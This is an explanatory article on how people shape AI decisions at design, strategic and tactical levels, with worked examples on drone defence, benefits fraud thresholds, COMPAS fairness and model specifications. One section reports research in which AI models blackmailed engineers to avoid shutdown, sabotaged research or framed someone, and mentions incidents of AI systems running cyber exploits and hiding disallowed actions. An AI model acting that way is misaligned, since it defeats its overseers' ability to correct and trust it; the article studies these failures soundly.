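# Human roles in AI decisions: design, deployment, and control in or on the loop

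## AI decisions and the three levels at which people shape them

Human roles in AI decisions are the ways in which people determine, limit or correct what an artificial intelligence (AI) system concludes and what happens as a result. Banks use AI systems to assess loan applications, hospitals to support diagnosis, welfare offices to work out who is eligible for benefits, and armed forces to find targets. People shape all of these outcomes, but usually different people do so at different stages. Engineers build the system, an organisation deploys it for some purpose, and someone then works with it or monitors it case by case.

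Public argument tends to focus on that last person, the one at the screen, and on whether he or she has "meaningful human control", which means enough control for humans to remain morally responsible for what the system does. The phrase comes from talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and is now also used for AI in general. But what the person at the screen can see, change or stop depends on choices that other people made earlier, sometimes years earlier. Sorting human choices into design, strategic and tactical levels helps readers take those earlier choices into account.

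### What counts as an AI decision

In *Who is controlling whom?*, a paper on AI in military, police and rescue work, Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023) define an AI decision as "the conclusion of an AI system with real-world consequences". They take artificial intelligence to be the attempt to replicate understanding and learning with an artefact. An AI technology is a single function that a computer can carry out towards that end, such as a particular machine learning model. On its own, it is of little use to a decision-maker. An AI system is a structured combination of such technologies for a particular context. A rescue robot, for instance, may combine one technology for recognising objects with others for its remaining tasks.

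An example from an earlier Swiss study by Christen, Mader and colleagues (2020), *Wenn Algorithmen für uns entscheiden* ("When algorithms decide for us"), shows why the whole system matters, not just its parts. One component of a self-driving car recognises a speed limit sign. The study calls this an "AI result", which is a decision only in a rudimentary sense. Other components detect a slower vehicle ahead, or use databases to calculate how likely that vehicle is to turn right. The combined results lead to the conclusion that the car should drive more slowly than the sign allows. The car slows down, and this is an AI decision.

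The phrase "with real-world consequences" is harder to apply to decision support, where an AI system advises and a person decides. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation. They frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this situation. It does not class advisory systems as automated decision-makers, but it wants organisations to treat them as if they ran autonomously wherever staff rely heavily on their output. That seems a sensible way to read the 2023 definition too, because a risk score's consequences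 depend on whether officers follow it, not on who formally makes the decision.

### Where the three levels come from

The division goes back to the 2020 study commissioned by TA-SWISS, the Swiss foundation for technology assessment. The foundation's project page, *When algorithms make the decisions*, dates the work from April 2018 to March 2020 and lists Markus Christen, Clemens Mader and Johann Čas as its leaders. The study has eighteen authors. A footnote credits the relevant section to three computer scientists at the University of Zurich, Daniele Dell'Aglio, Abraham Bernstein and Lorenz Hilty, so the usual attribution to Christen reflects who led the project more than who drafted the idea.

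Christen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that an AI decision depends on human decisions in three respects. People make design decisions when they combine AI technologies into a system. They make a strategic decision when they choose to use that system in a certain context, for example in place of a human decision-maker. At what Christen and colleagues call the tactical level, people decide when and how humans should check the results. This level includes several arrangements: a person who selects from the system's proposals (human in the loop), a person who observes the system and holds a kind of veto (human on the loop), a person and a system that work as a cooperative group, and regular checks such as audits.

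Three years later, Christen and colleagues restated the division. They kept the terms "design decisions" and "strategic decisions" but replaced the label "tactical level" with a looser description of how humans interact with a system, in which people choose the data that train it, control some of its operations, audit it and maintain it. Christen and colleagues then set design and strategic decisions aside to study control during a mission, where they distinguish the people or systems that oversee the task from those that carry it out.

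The two versions leave it unclear which level some choices belong to. Under the 2023 wording, choosing training data is an interaction with the system, but a team that picks the data before release is still building it. Audits are also hard to place, because an auditor who reviews a thousand past loan refusals is not deciding anybody's loan. Even the choice to have a human on the loop is about how oversight is arranged, and an organisation normally makes it well before any particular case comes up.

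We can distinguish the three levels by what a decision determines. A design decision sets the system's goal, data, thresholds, defaults and interface. A strategic decision determines whether to use an AI system at all, for what purpose, where and within what limits. A tactical decision concerns a particular case or task while the system is in use. For example, a rule that a clerk must check every tenth refusal is strategic, while what the clerk does with each of those refusals is tactical. The levels overlap when the system learns from human corrections or ratings, because tactical decisions then help shape how it treats later cases.

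### Provider, deployer, operator

The three levels are kinds of choice, and separate terms describe the people and organisations that make those choices. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a hospital, a bank or a police force. The operator is the person who works with or supervises the system in use. The EDPS uses all three terms in roughly these senses. The EU's AI Act, however, uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and several other businesses.

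The roles correspond only roughly to the three levels, with the provider responsible for design, the deployer for strategy, and the operator for tactics. A deployer that adjusts the threshold at which a fraud detector raises an alarm changes the design, and a provider that sells a system for one purpose only limits the deployer's strategic options in advance. One organization can also hold two roles, as when a hospital builds its own diagnostic tool and is both provider and deployer.

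The scheme leaves out two parties, the subject and the government. *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, an article that analyzes the phrase word by word, lists both alongside the designer and operator as actors who may each need some control. It also raises the question of what exactly a human is controlling. The subject is the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant or a patient. This person usually makes no choice at any of the three levels and may not know that a system was involved.

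### The armed drone

Christen and colleagues illustrate the problem of control with an invented emergency that Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) had already used in an experiment, in *Capable but Amoral?*. A drone, apparently carrying a bomb, is flying towards a sports stadium. A defence system can bring it down using its own drones, which carry net guns. However, the attacker is over a populated area and the bomb will probably explode on impact, so any interception is likely to harm somebody. The AI system tracks the drone and predicts its path. It combines this with the positions of the defence drones and population density data to calculate crash zones where it expects little collateral damage, then concludes where the drone should come down. A human operator receives the acceptable crash sites and the system's conclusion, and can either confirm the conclusion or veto it and choose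 another site.

That last choice is the only human one that the story shows directly. The rest lie behind it.

At the design level, people decided what the system should minimise. They chose "expected collateral damage", one option among several, which could count only deaths, include injuries, or give extra weight to a hospital. They used population density to estimate who is on the ground, from a source that may record where people live rather than where they are on a Saturday afternoon. They set the cut-off for an "acceptable" crash site and decided that the operator would see the system's own conclusion next to the options. They also had to decide whether the system waits or acts if the operator does not answer. The vignette is ambiguous about this. An operator who "confirms" suggests a system that waits, but in the bad outcome the paper later describes, the system's choice goes through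 because the supervisor does not intervene.

A city or a ministry makes the strategic choices. It decided to protect the stadium with an AI system instead of human pilots, and to permit interceptions over inhabited streets. It selected and trained the operators and decided how many incidents one operator must handle. Whether to intercept at all, or to clear the stadium instead, is also a strategic choice. Christen and colleagues state explicitly that the overseer in a mission does not reopen such questions. The overseer only chooses among options with a reasonable chance of fulfilling the mission.

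The only decisions left at the tactical level are whether to spend precious seconds finding out who is at the proposed site, whether to confirm or veto that site, and where else to send the wreckage.

In the bad outcome, the system picks a park because the data show few people there. The supervisor, in a hurry and preoccupied by the recommendation, does not look into who those people are. The local kindergarten is holding its annual garden party in the park, and many children die. Christen and colleagues expect that the blame will fall on the supervisor, "who, however, could hardly have second-guessed the decision". The three levels help explain why this is unfair. The deaths resulted from a density figure with no information about that day's events, an objective that only counted heads, and a time limit that discouraged checking, none of which the supervisor chose. The supervisor's tactical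 omission also contributed, and a different supervisor might have caught the error. But a review that examined only the supervisor would leave the same data, objective and time limit in place for the next drone.

### The EU expert group's three modes

A second set of three terms is also widely used, and it can be confused with the three levels because the two partly overlap. In April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up by the European Commission, presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The first of the guidelines' seven requirements is human agency and oversight, and the group named three ways to achieve it.

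The group defined human-in-the-loop as the capability for a human to intervene in every decision cycle of the system, and added that in many cases this is neither feasible nor desirable. Human-on-the-loop is the capability to intervene during the system's design cycle and to monitor its operation. Human-in-command is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. That includes deciding not to use it, setting how much discretion humans keep during use, and ensuring that someone can override a decision.

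| Level of human choice | EU human-in-the-loop | EU human-on-the-loop | EU human-in-command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: how the system is built | Outside its scope | Included: intervention during the design cycle | Touched indirectly, through oversight of overall effects |
| Strategic: whether, where and within what limits to use it | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Included: when and how to use the system, or not to use it |
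| Tactical: particular cases while the system is in use | Included: intervention in every decision cycle | Included: monitoring of operation | Partly included: the ability to override a decision |

The middle column differs from common usage, because most engineers and researchers use "on the loop" only for oversight of a system that is already running, not for involvement in its design. In its summary of existing usage, for example, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes humans in the loop as an active part of the system's operational cycle, and humans on the loop as mainly supervising and stepping in only when necessary. Tolmeijer and colleagues likewise use the term for an AI system that makes the decisions and a human overseer who can veto them. The Swiss study of 2020 uses both meanings. Its technical chapter defines the human on the loop as an observer with a veto, but some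 forty pages later Christen and colleagues list the EU group's three modes without noting that the term has a broader meaning there.

The difference matters in practice. If a provider assures a hospital that its triage software has "a human on the loop", the hospital would do well to ask which sense the provider means. In the narrower sense, somebody watches the software while patients are waiting and can stop it. In the EU group's sense, the phrase could refer mostly to engineers' work before the sale, along with some monitoring of the software in operation. The EU group's terms are still in use. In May 2026, the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), presented all three as different ways to arrange human intervention according to context and risk.

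Human-in-command fits a single level most closely, because it is mostly strategic. It includes decisions about whether and where to use a system, which people overlook when they think of oversight only as supervising a system while it runs. An authority that declines to buy the drone defence, or allows its use only over open water, has more control over where drones fall than any operator will have.

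### Why no AI decision is wholly independent of people

Both Swiss works connect the three levels to a claim about human involvement in AI decisions. In 2020, Christen and colleagues concluded that completely decoupling AI decisions from human ones is not a realistic scenario. The 2023 work makes the stronger claim that AI decisions "are never totally independent from human decision-making" and that humans will always be involved in the use of AI systems.

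1. An AI decision is the conclusion of an AI system, and such a system is a combination of technologies.
2. Humans decide how to combine the technologies.
3. Humans decide whether to use the system in a given context.
4. Humans interact with the system, for example by choosing its training data, controlling some operations, auditing it and maintaining it, and this affects what it decides.
5. A decision that depends on a human choice is not wholly independent of human decision-making.

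So no AI decision is wholly independent of human decision-making. The fifth premise is unstated in the paper, but the conclusion depends on it, and the premise is hard to deny.

The argument needs only one of premises 2 to 4 to be true. A missile that selects its own target after launch has no human supervisor during its flight, but people built it and fired it. A computer worm can spread to machines where nobody decided to put it, which counts against premise 3, but people still wrote the worm. A real exception would have to be a system that no human designed, deployed or maintained. Even an AI system that other AI systems built and switched on would depend on people indirectly, because people built and started the earliest systems in the chain.

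The 2020 study includes dependence on human choices at all three levels in its definition of an AI decision. This makes an AI decision independent of humans impossible by definition, but it does not establish anything about machines. The 2023 paper leaves the dependence out of the definition and argues for it separately. This approach is better because the claim could then, in principle, turn out to be false.

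A claim that holds even at ten removes from a human decision is a weak one. Christen and colleagues infer from it that the idea of "fully autonomous" or "superintelligent" systems, entirely independent of human decisions, is beside the point. This follows for systems that are "fully autonomous" in the strictest sense, but not for "superintelligent" ones, which would far exceed human ability but could still have human makers. People who worry about such systems worry about what they would do after humans had built them. The 2020 study was more cautious and covered only applied AI, leaving out general AI.

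### From involvement to control

Even if people are involved in every AI decision, they do not necessarily control every one. Christen and colleagues do not claim that they do, and much of their paper is about how hard control is in practice, but the two are easy to conflate in a speech or a sales brochure. A decision can depend on people who do not control it, just as everything you have ever done depended on your grandparents, who control none of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) observes that academics, AI companies and governments now all discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Pointing out that AI systems have human makers and owners does not answer that worry.

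To control a decision, people need at least the power to change it and enough knowledge and time to tell when a change is needed. They can be involved in a decision and still lack any of these. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

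*What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes a scenario in which a drone asks its operators to authorise a strike on a vehicle. The drone predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. With three seconds left, the operator is still thinking. With one second left, the drone fires without having received either approval or rejection, and six noncombatants die. Public discussion then turns to whether the operator had meaningful control, which the piece calls the wrong question. The three levels explain why, because someone had earlier built or approved a weapon that could fire without an answer, and an operator who was still deciding then had no more effect than an absent one. Tolmeijer and colleagues note in passing that having a human present to authorise the use of force does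 not amount to control.

In both cases, people are in the wrong place or have too little time. A deeper difficulty arises when people are missing from part of the design itself, which machine learning brought about some time ago. TA-SWISS's *Kopflos klug*, the short version of the 2020 study for general readers, contrasts machine learning with the older way of solving problems by computer. In the older way, a person identified the problem, wrote the rules for solving it, applied them and corrected them when they failed. In machine learning, large amounts of data give the problem its structure, the rules develop from patterns in the data, and the system makes many of its own adjustments as more data come in. People are outside much of this process, though they can still reject the result. A bank employee who rejects a result is judging a forecast based on other customers' repayment records.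 TA-SWISS adds that the situation becomes delicate when the person who makes the final decision understands the tool less and less.

People may make even fewer of the design decisions when AI systems write the software. Suppose that the provider of the drone defence gives a coding system a one-page brief to find the crash site with the lowest expected casualties. The coding system writes the program, a second AI system tests it, and an engineer approves the release when the tests pass. For districts with no density data, the program uses the average of the surrounding districts, so it treats a fairground among farms as almost empty. No person chose this rule or knows about it. Every premise of the argument above still holds, since humans wrote the brief, approved the release, bought the product and supervised its use. But premise 2 holds only weakly, because the only human design decision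 behind the estimate for the fairground was to leave the design to a machine.

The three levels still help here because they apply twice. The coding system is itself an AI system, and the program it writes is an AI decision because it is a conclusion with real-world consequences. The provider is a deployer of the coding system. It made a strategic decision about which parts of the product to hand over to it and what checks to require, and its engineer was an operator who could reject the result. Although nobody at the company wrote the fairground rule, anyone who wants to know how it got through can question both the provider and the engineer.

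A person can still control a program without writing every line of it. Programmers have long let compilers turn their code into machine instructions that they never read, and they are still considered in control of their programs. But a compiler has to preserve the meaning of what the programmer wrote, whereas a coding system adds meaning that the brief left out, as it did with the fairground rule. People can remain in control if the brief and the tests specify the behaviour that matters, and if someone can refuse or withdraw the product when the brief and tests fail to do so.

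Ordinary program code is easier to inspect than a trained model, because an engineer can open it and find the rule about missing districts. But this helps only if someone looks. A provider that lets a coding system produce more code than its staff can review gives up this advantage. That is a strategic decision, even if nobody at the company thought of it as one.

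## Design decisions: what is settled before any case arises

The company that let a coding system write its drone software made a design decision about the fairground without knowing it. Most design decisions are less hidden, but the people who work with a finished system still encounter them as fixed facts about how it behaves. Suppose a local authority wants software to find overpaid benefit claims. Before the first claim goes through, the software needs a goal, past claims to learn from, a threshold for flagging a claim, a rule for what happens when nobody responds, a screen, and a rule for which claims go to a person. Somebody chooses each of these or accepts the supplier's defaults.

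### The goal and the data

The authority could look for the claims most likely to contain an error, for the largest overpayments, or for deliberate fraud, and each search would lead to different people. A search for large sums leads to big families with high rents, even if they make no more mistakes than anyone else. A search for fraud misses honest errors, which may cost more in total. Once the developers have chosen a goal, even a careful clerk who checks a score is only checking how well the software met that goal. The operator of the drone defence was in the same position, and could compare crash sites, but the system had ranked all of them by expected damage.

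The training data determine what the software treats as normal. The authority knows the true outcome only for claims that its staff have investigated. If they often investigated self-employed claimants and rarely pensioners, the records will contain many errors by the self-employed and few by pensioners, whatever the real rates are. A model trained on these records flags more claims by the self-employed, and investigating those claims adds more records of the same kind. No clerk could discover this pattern from a single file, because each flagged claim may well contain an error.

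Developers can also leave sensitive attributes out of the data, but Christen and colleagues noted in 2020 that an algorithm that ignores sex or social status can still infer them from correlated features, and is sometimes less accurate. For example, part-time work and a gap of some years in an employment record would strongly suggest a claimant's sex.

Training data also never covers every case. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, lists among the main limitations of AI that it works well within the scope of its training data but may do poorly on cases that differ statistically from that data. When developers choose the data, they therefore also choose which future claimants the software will assess worst, though they rarely record who those claimants are.

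### Where to draw the line

Software of this kind usually calculates a probability for each claim, and a threshold turns the probability into a flag. Assume that a flag leads the authority to suspend payment, and let p be the probability that the authority really is overpaying the claim. If the software flags the claim, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the false alarm has a cost, C_FP, which is mostly the harm to a family that loses money it was entitled to. If the software lets the claim pass, it is wrong with probability p, and the miss costs C_FN, the money that the authority goes on losing. Flagging has the lower expected cost when

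(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which is the same as saying that p must exceed the threshold

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm costs 4 and a miss costs 1, the threshold t is 0.8, and the software should flag a claim only when the probability that it is overpaid is above t. At a probability of 0.7, the expected cost is 1.2 for flagging the claim and 0.7 for passing it, so the software should pass it even though it is probably overpaid. With the costs swapped, the threshold drops to 0.2, and the software flags many claims that are probably fine.

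The formula also works in reverse, so any threshold t implies that a false alarm is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a miss. An engineer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. If a manager then raises it to 0.95 because the investigators cannot keep up, the authority is treating a false alarm as nineteen times as bad as a miss, probably without anyone intending it.

The derivation assumes that the probabilities are accurate, that correct decisions do no harm and that an error does the same harm whichever family it affects. The last assumption is the least plausible. A few weeks without payment are a nuisance for a household with savings but may mean eviction for one without. A clerk can allow for this difference, but only in claims that the threshold has already selected for review.

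### Silence, screens and referrals

Suppose a clerk has ten days to review each flagged claim. The developers must decide what happens on the eleventh day if the clerk has not reviewed it. Even with the same clerk, screen and claims, this decision determines whether the clerk is in or on the loop. The clerk is on the loop if payment stops unless they object, and in the loop if payment continues until they agree to stop it.

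The difference between the two defaults matters when the office is short of staff. Suppose 300 flagged claims run out of time, and 90% of them really are overpaid. Under the first default, 30 families wrongly lose their money without anyone having looked at their files. Under the second, 270 overpayments continue. The authority counts a wrongful suspension as 4 times as bad as a continued overpayment, so by its figures the harm is 120 under the first default and 270 under the second, which favors the harsher rule. An official who finds that result hard to accept should reconsider whether 4 was a serious estimate of what a wrongful suspension does to a family.

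The screen limits what the clerk can dispute. A label that reads "high risk" makes a claim scored 0.81 look like one scored 0.99. If the screen lists the facts that raised the score most, the clerk may notice that one of them is out of date. In the drone defence, showing the date of the population data beside each crash site would have given the operator something to question.

The authority could also let the software settle clear claims alone and refer only the doubtful ones to a clerk. The same cost calculation can determine which claims to refer. Suppose that a clerk's review costs 0.4 on the same scale and that clerks are always right. The software should then act alone only when the expected cost of its decision is below 0.4. Passing a claim has an expected cost of p, so the software can pass claims with p below 0.4. Suspending a claim has an expected cost of 4 × (1 − p), which is below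 0.4 when p is above 0.9, so the software can suspend those claims. It should refer claims with p between 0.4 and 0.9 to a clerk.

Real clerks make mistakes. If these cost 0.3 per claim on average, a referral costs 0.7 in total, and the band shrinks to claims between 0.7 and 0.825. Once a referral costs more than 0.8, no claim is worth referring, because the expected cost of the software's errors never exceeds 0.8. The case for human review therefore depends on how good the reviewers are, and without measuring this, a designer can only guess how wide the band should be.

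A referral rule of this kind also catches only cases where the model's confidence is low, and a model can be wrong when its confidence is high. In the drone example, nothing marked the population figure for the park as doubtful, so the rule would not have referred that site to a person. Designers can add cruder rules, such as referring every case from a group with few past records or every case where lives are at stake. An organisation may revise its rules during use, but until it does, they determine which cases a person sees.

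### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

COMPAS, a tool from the US company Northpointe, estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and judges consult it when they consider early release. ProPublica, a US investigative journalism organisation, published an analysis of it in 2016, which Christen and colleagues discuss. Race was not among the tool's inputs, but among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated black people as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white people.

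ProPublica suspected a discriminatory practice behind the result. Christen and colleagues consider the cause more complicated than careless or prejudiced programmers, a problem that better training or a more diverse team might have helped to solve. COMPAS had passed a test for discrimination that used a different standard, under which people with the same score should reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. If a score of 0.3 went with a reoffending rate of 30% among white offenders and 50% among black offenders, a judge would need a separate cut-off for each race to correct for the difference. Developers prevent this by calibrating the scores, which means adjusting them until each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in every group.

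Both standards are reasonable ideas of fairness, and some counting shows why a tool can seldom meet both. Let p now be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and this is what ProPublica objected to. In a group of N people the tool correctly flags TPR × p × N. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives

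FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here are two invented groups of 1,000 people each, with PPV and TPR both at 0.7.

| | Group A (base rate 50%) | Group B (base rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 350 | 210 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

In both groups, 70% of the people the tool flags go on to reoffend, and the tool flags 70% of those who reoffend. But people in Group A who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in Group B.

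A developer can close the gap in false positive rates by giving up something else. To lower Group A's rate to 12.9% while keeping the PPV at 0.7, the tool would have to catch only 30% of Group A's reoffenders, against 70% of Group B's. If it lowers Group A's rate but still catches 70% of reoffenders in both groups, a flag will be right about 84% of the time in Group A and 70% in Group B. The developer can avoid this trade-off only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags the wrong person. Calibration differs slightly from equal PPV because it concerns each score rather than everyone above a cut-off, but Christen and colleagues cite mathematical work in which requirements of this general kind also conflict.

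A judge who reviews one prisoner at a time cannot remove the difference in false positive rates, because those rates describe groups and do not appear in any single file. The judge also cannot tell which flagged people in Group A are among the 150 and which are among the 350, because that depends on what they do after release. Every flagged person in either group carries the same 70% risk, so a judge who treats equal risks equally will reproduce the difference exactly.

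A judge who knows things that the tool does not can reduce false positives in both groups without closing the gap between them. Suppose this knowledge raises the PPV to 0.9 in both groups. The false positive rates fall to 7.8% for Group A and 3.3% for Group B, so fewer people are wrongly flagged. But Group A's rate is still 2.33 times Group B's, because with equal PPV and equal TPR the ratio depends only on the base rates. To close the gap, the judge would have to release people from Group A at a level of risk that keeps people from Group B in prison. A legislature might be able to defend such a policy, but a judge who adopted it case by case would be changing the developer's choice without telling anyone.

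The base rates can still be biased, because they come from records. If the police watch one group more closely, more of its reoffending gets recorded.

Christen and colleagues add that laws leave room for interpretation and that people understand values such as fairness in several ways, but a developer has to choose one meaning. They ask who should make that choice. With COMPAS, a private company had made it before a judge saw a score. They also ask whether courts should rely at all on predictions of acts that a prisoner has neither committed nor planned. Choosing a fairness criterion does not settle this strategic question.

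### Designing the behaviour of general-purpose models

COMPAS does one job, but a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude gives medical information, writes code and drafts letters, so no developer can rate how bad every possible error would be. Developers instead describe in words how the model should behave and train it to do so. OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec. The October 2026 revision, presented in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says it did this because models need good judgement in situations that their instructions do not address.

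The updated Model Spec involves several of the same kinds of choices as the benefits office. Its closest equivalent to a goal is faithfulness to human intent, and it addresses the trade-off between errors without using numbers. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from it that contrasts two failures. A model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they did not anticipate, while one that privately decides what they "really" want substitutes its judgement for theirs. As a compromise, GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its forecast of that regret as the user's decision.

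The Spec also settles who may change what. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Anthropic has a similar order for Claude, starting with Anthropic itself, followed by the "operators" who build products on its models (mostly deployers in the terms used here) and then end users.

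According to Mowshowitz, only the Spec itself can contain root-level instructions. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weak defaults that even implicit signals can override. The October revision moved one principle, that GPT should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets this but reports an AI model's assessment that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do. The move is still a clear example of a design decision, because OpenAI changed the rule's rank for every later conversation without any particular one in mind.

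A threshold of 0.8 applies as soon as an engineer sets it, but a value in a Spec applies only as far as training has instilled it. Constantin reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The preface to *Claude's constitution* (2026), Anthropic's corresponding document for Claude, also warns that the model's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

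### Cases that nobody foresaw

Critics of settling matters in advance argue that designers cannot foresee every case, and that behaviour trained on the cases they did foresee may not carry over to the rest. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revised Spec, which bears on the first point, is that many of its new examples have answers that several considerations already favour, so they do not teach the model or the reader what to do when values conflict.

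Specialised software applies a threshold to an unforeseen claim exactly as it does to any other, and the harm comes from that rigidity. A general-purpose model may adapt sensibly to a new situation, but nobody can be sure that a value it learned in training will still guide it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) supplies evidence on both sides. In earlier research by Anthropic, some AI models placed in fictional dilemmas blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, beginning with about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Across three tests, of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. With transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics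 and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data of this kind brought it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, as the critics would predict. Such training also makes the test less useful, because it stops detecting a problem that is still there.

Other evidence comes from training data that looked quite unlike the test. In one set of conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude only gave advice. Training on these conversations matched the best results on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did best on an older version of Anthropic's separate alignment assessment. The most important step in preparing the conversations was the last, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without it, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment,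 training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also suggest why the model originally failed. Almost all of the safety training at the time was chat, with no tools for the model to use. They think that when Claude faced a dilemma in which it could act, it fell back on what it had absorbed from its first round of training on general text, including science fiction about AIs that go wrong. In a version of the sabotage test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the designers' mistake resembles the one in the benefits office, because the model did badly in the kind of situation that the training data hardly covered.

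These results make the second criticism too sweeping as a general rule, since some training clearly reaches well beyond its own examples. They do less to answer the first. A 19% blackmail rate is still high, and people designed the audits too, so an audit covers only the kinds of trouble that somebody thought of. The same limit applies to the encouraging results of Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery, that each already had a name and a public test. The best methods carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not trained on, to audits in longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

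Lindsey is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December 2026 for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Kutasov and colleagues had reported seven months earlier that the best of many methods can generalise, while Lindsey describes what often happens, so both can be right. A hospital or bank that buys access to such a model would be safer planning around Lindsey's description. The buyer can learn from published values what the provider is aiming for, but still has to test the model on its own kinds of cases.

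### What value-sensitive design can deliver

Designers can also reply that they would foresee more if they asked more people. Value-sensitive design, which the information scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, is a method for doing this. Designers work out whom a system affects and which values are at stake for them, study those people through interviews and observation, and examine how particular technical features support or obstruct those values. They repeat these steps as the design changes. The method requires them to include indirect stakeholders, who never use the system but live with its results, such as the families whose claims the software scores. Xu's human-centred AI similarly requires developers to build AI with people as well as for them.

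The drone defence shows what the method could achieve. Developers who talked to schools, residents and park wardens would very probably have learned that crowds gather in places where the population data show hardly anybody. They could then have added a calendar of events or a live camera image, either of which would have cost little compared with the system. The calendar might have included the kindergarten's annual party, but it would not have helped if the teachers had moved a party to the park that same morning.

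With COMPAS, the method could not resolve the mathematical conflict between criteria. Prisoners might want equal false positive rates, while victims' groups might want the tool to catch as many reoffenders as possible and judges might want a score that means the same for everyone. Interviews would reveal these wishes before the tool reached a court, and developers could show people figures like those in the table and ask which loss they would rather accept. But the method contains no rule for whose preference should prevail, so somebody with authority still has to choose. After a proper consultation, that person at least knows that there is a choice and can give reasons for it.

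A general-purpose model affects at least hundreds of millions of people. Constantin reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance in the new Spec. Most respondents will be people who already follow such documents, and OpenAI decides what to do with their answers. This consultation can improve the choice of values, but it does not address Lindsey's worry about whether training will get the model to act on those values in a situation that neither OpenAI nor the public has thought of.

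## Strategic decisions: whether, where and within what limits to use a system

A hospital or bank that tests a model on its own cases is preparing a strategic decision. Such decisions are the main part of what the EU expert group called human-in-command. An organisation can also make one without noticing, for instance by letting a trial continue past its end date. For the benefits authority, the decision has six parts.

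| Part | What the benefits authority has to settle |
|---|---|
| Use or non-use | Whether to score claims by software, hire more investigators or accept some overpayment |
| Purpose | Whether a flag may start an inquiry, suspend a payment or support a prosecution |
| Setting | Which benefits, regions and groups of claimants the software covers |
| Limits | The largest sum it may act on alone, and the claims it must never act on |
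| Staffing of oversight | How many clerks review flags, with what training and how much time |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Which results oblige the authority to stop, and who gives the order |

Review staffing and conditions for withdrawal are easy to overlook, because the software can start without them. Suppose the software flags 12,000 claims a year and the authority assigns one clerk, who works 1,600 hours, to review them. The clerk then has eight minutes for each claim, a limit that possibly nobody discussed. Conditions for withdrawal are easier to agree before the launch, because afterwards the managers who would have to stop the system are often the ones who promised the savings.

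### Borderline cases

A design decision changes what the system does with a given claim. A strategic decision leaves the system unchanged but changes which claims it receives or what happens after it flags one. A tactical decision settles only one claim.

Suppose the authority has used its software for housing benefit and now extends it to disability benefit. This is a strategic decision, even if no engineer changes the program. If the provider first retrains the model on disability claims, the extension also involves a design decision. Without retraining, the authority is relying on an old design decision, the choice of training data, for people the developers did not have in mind.

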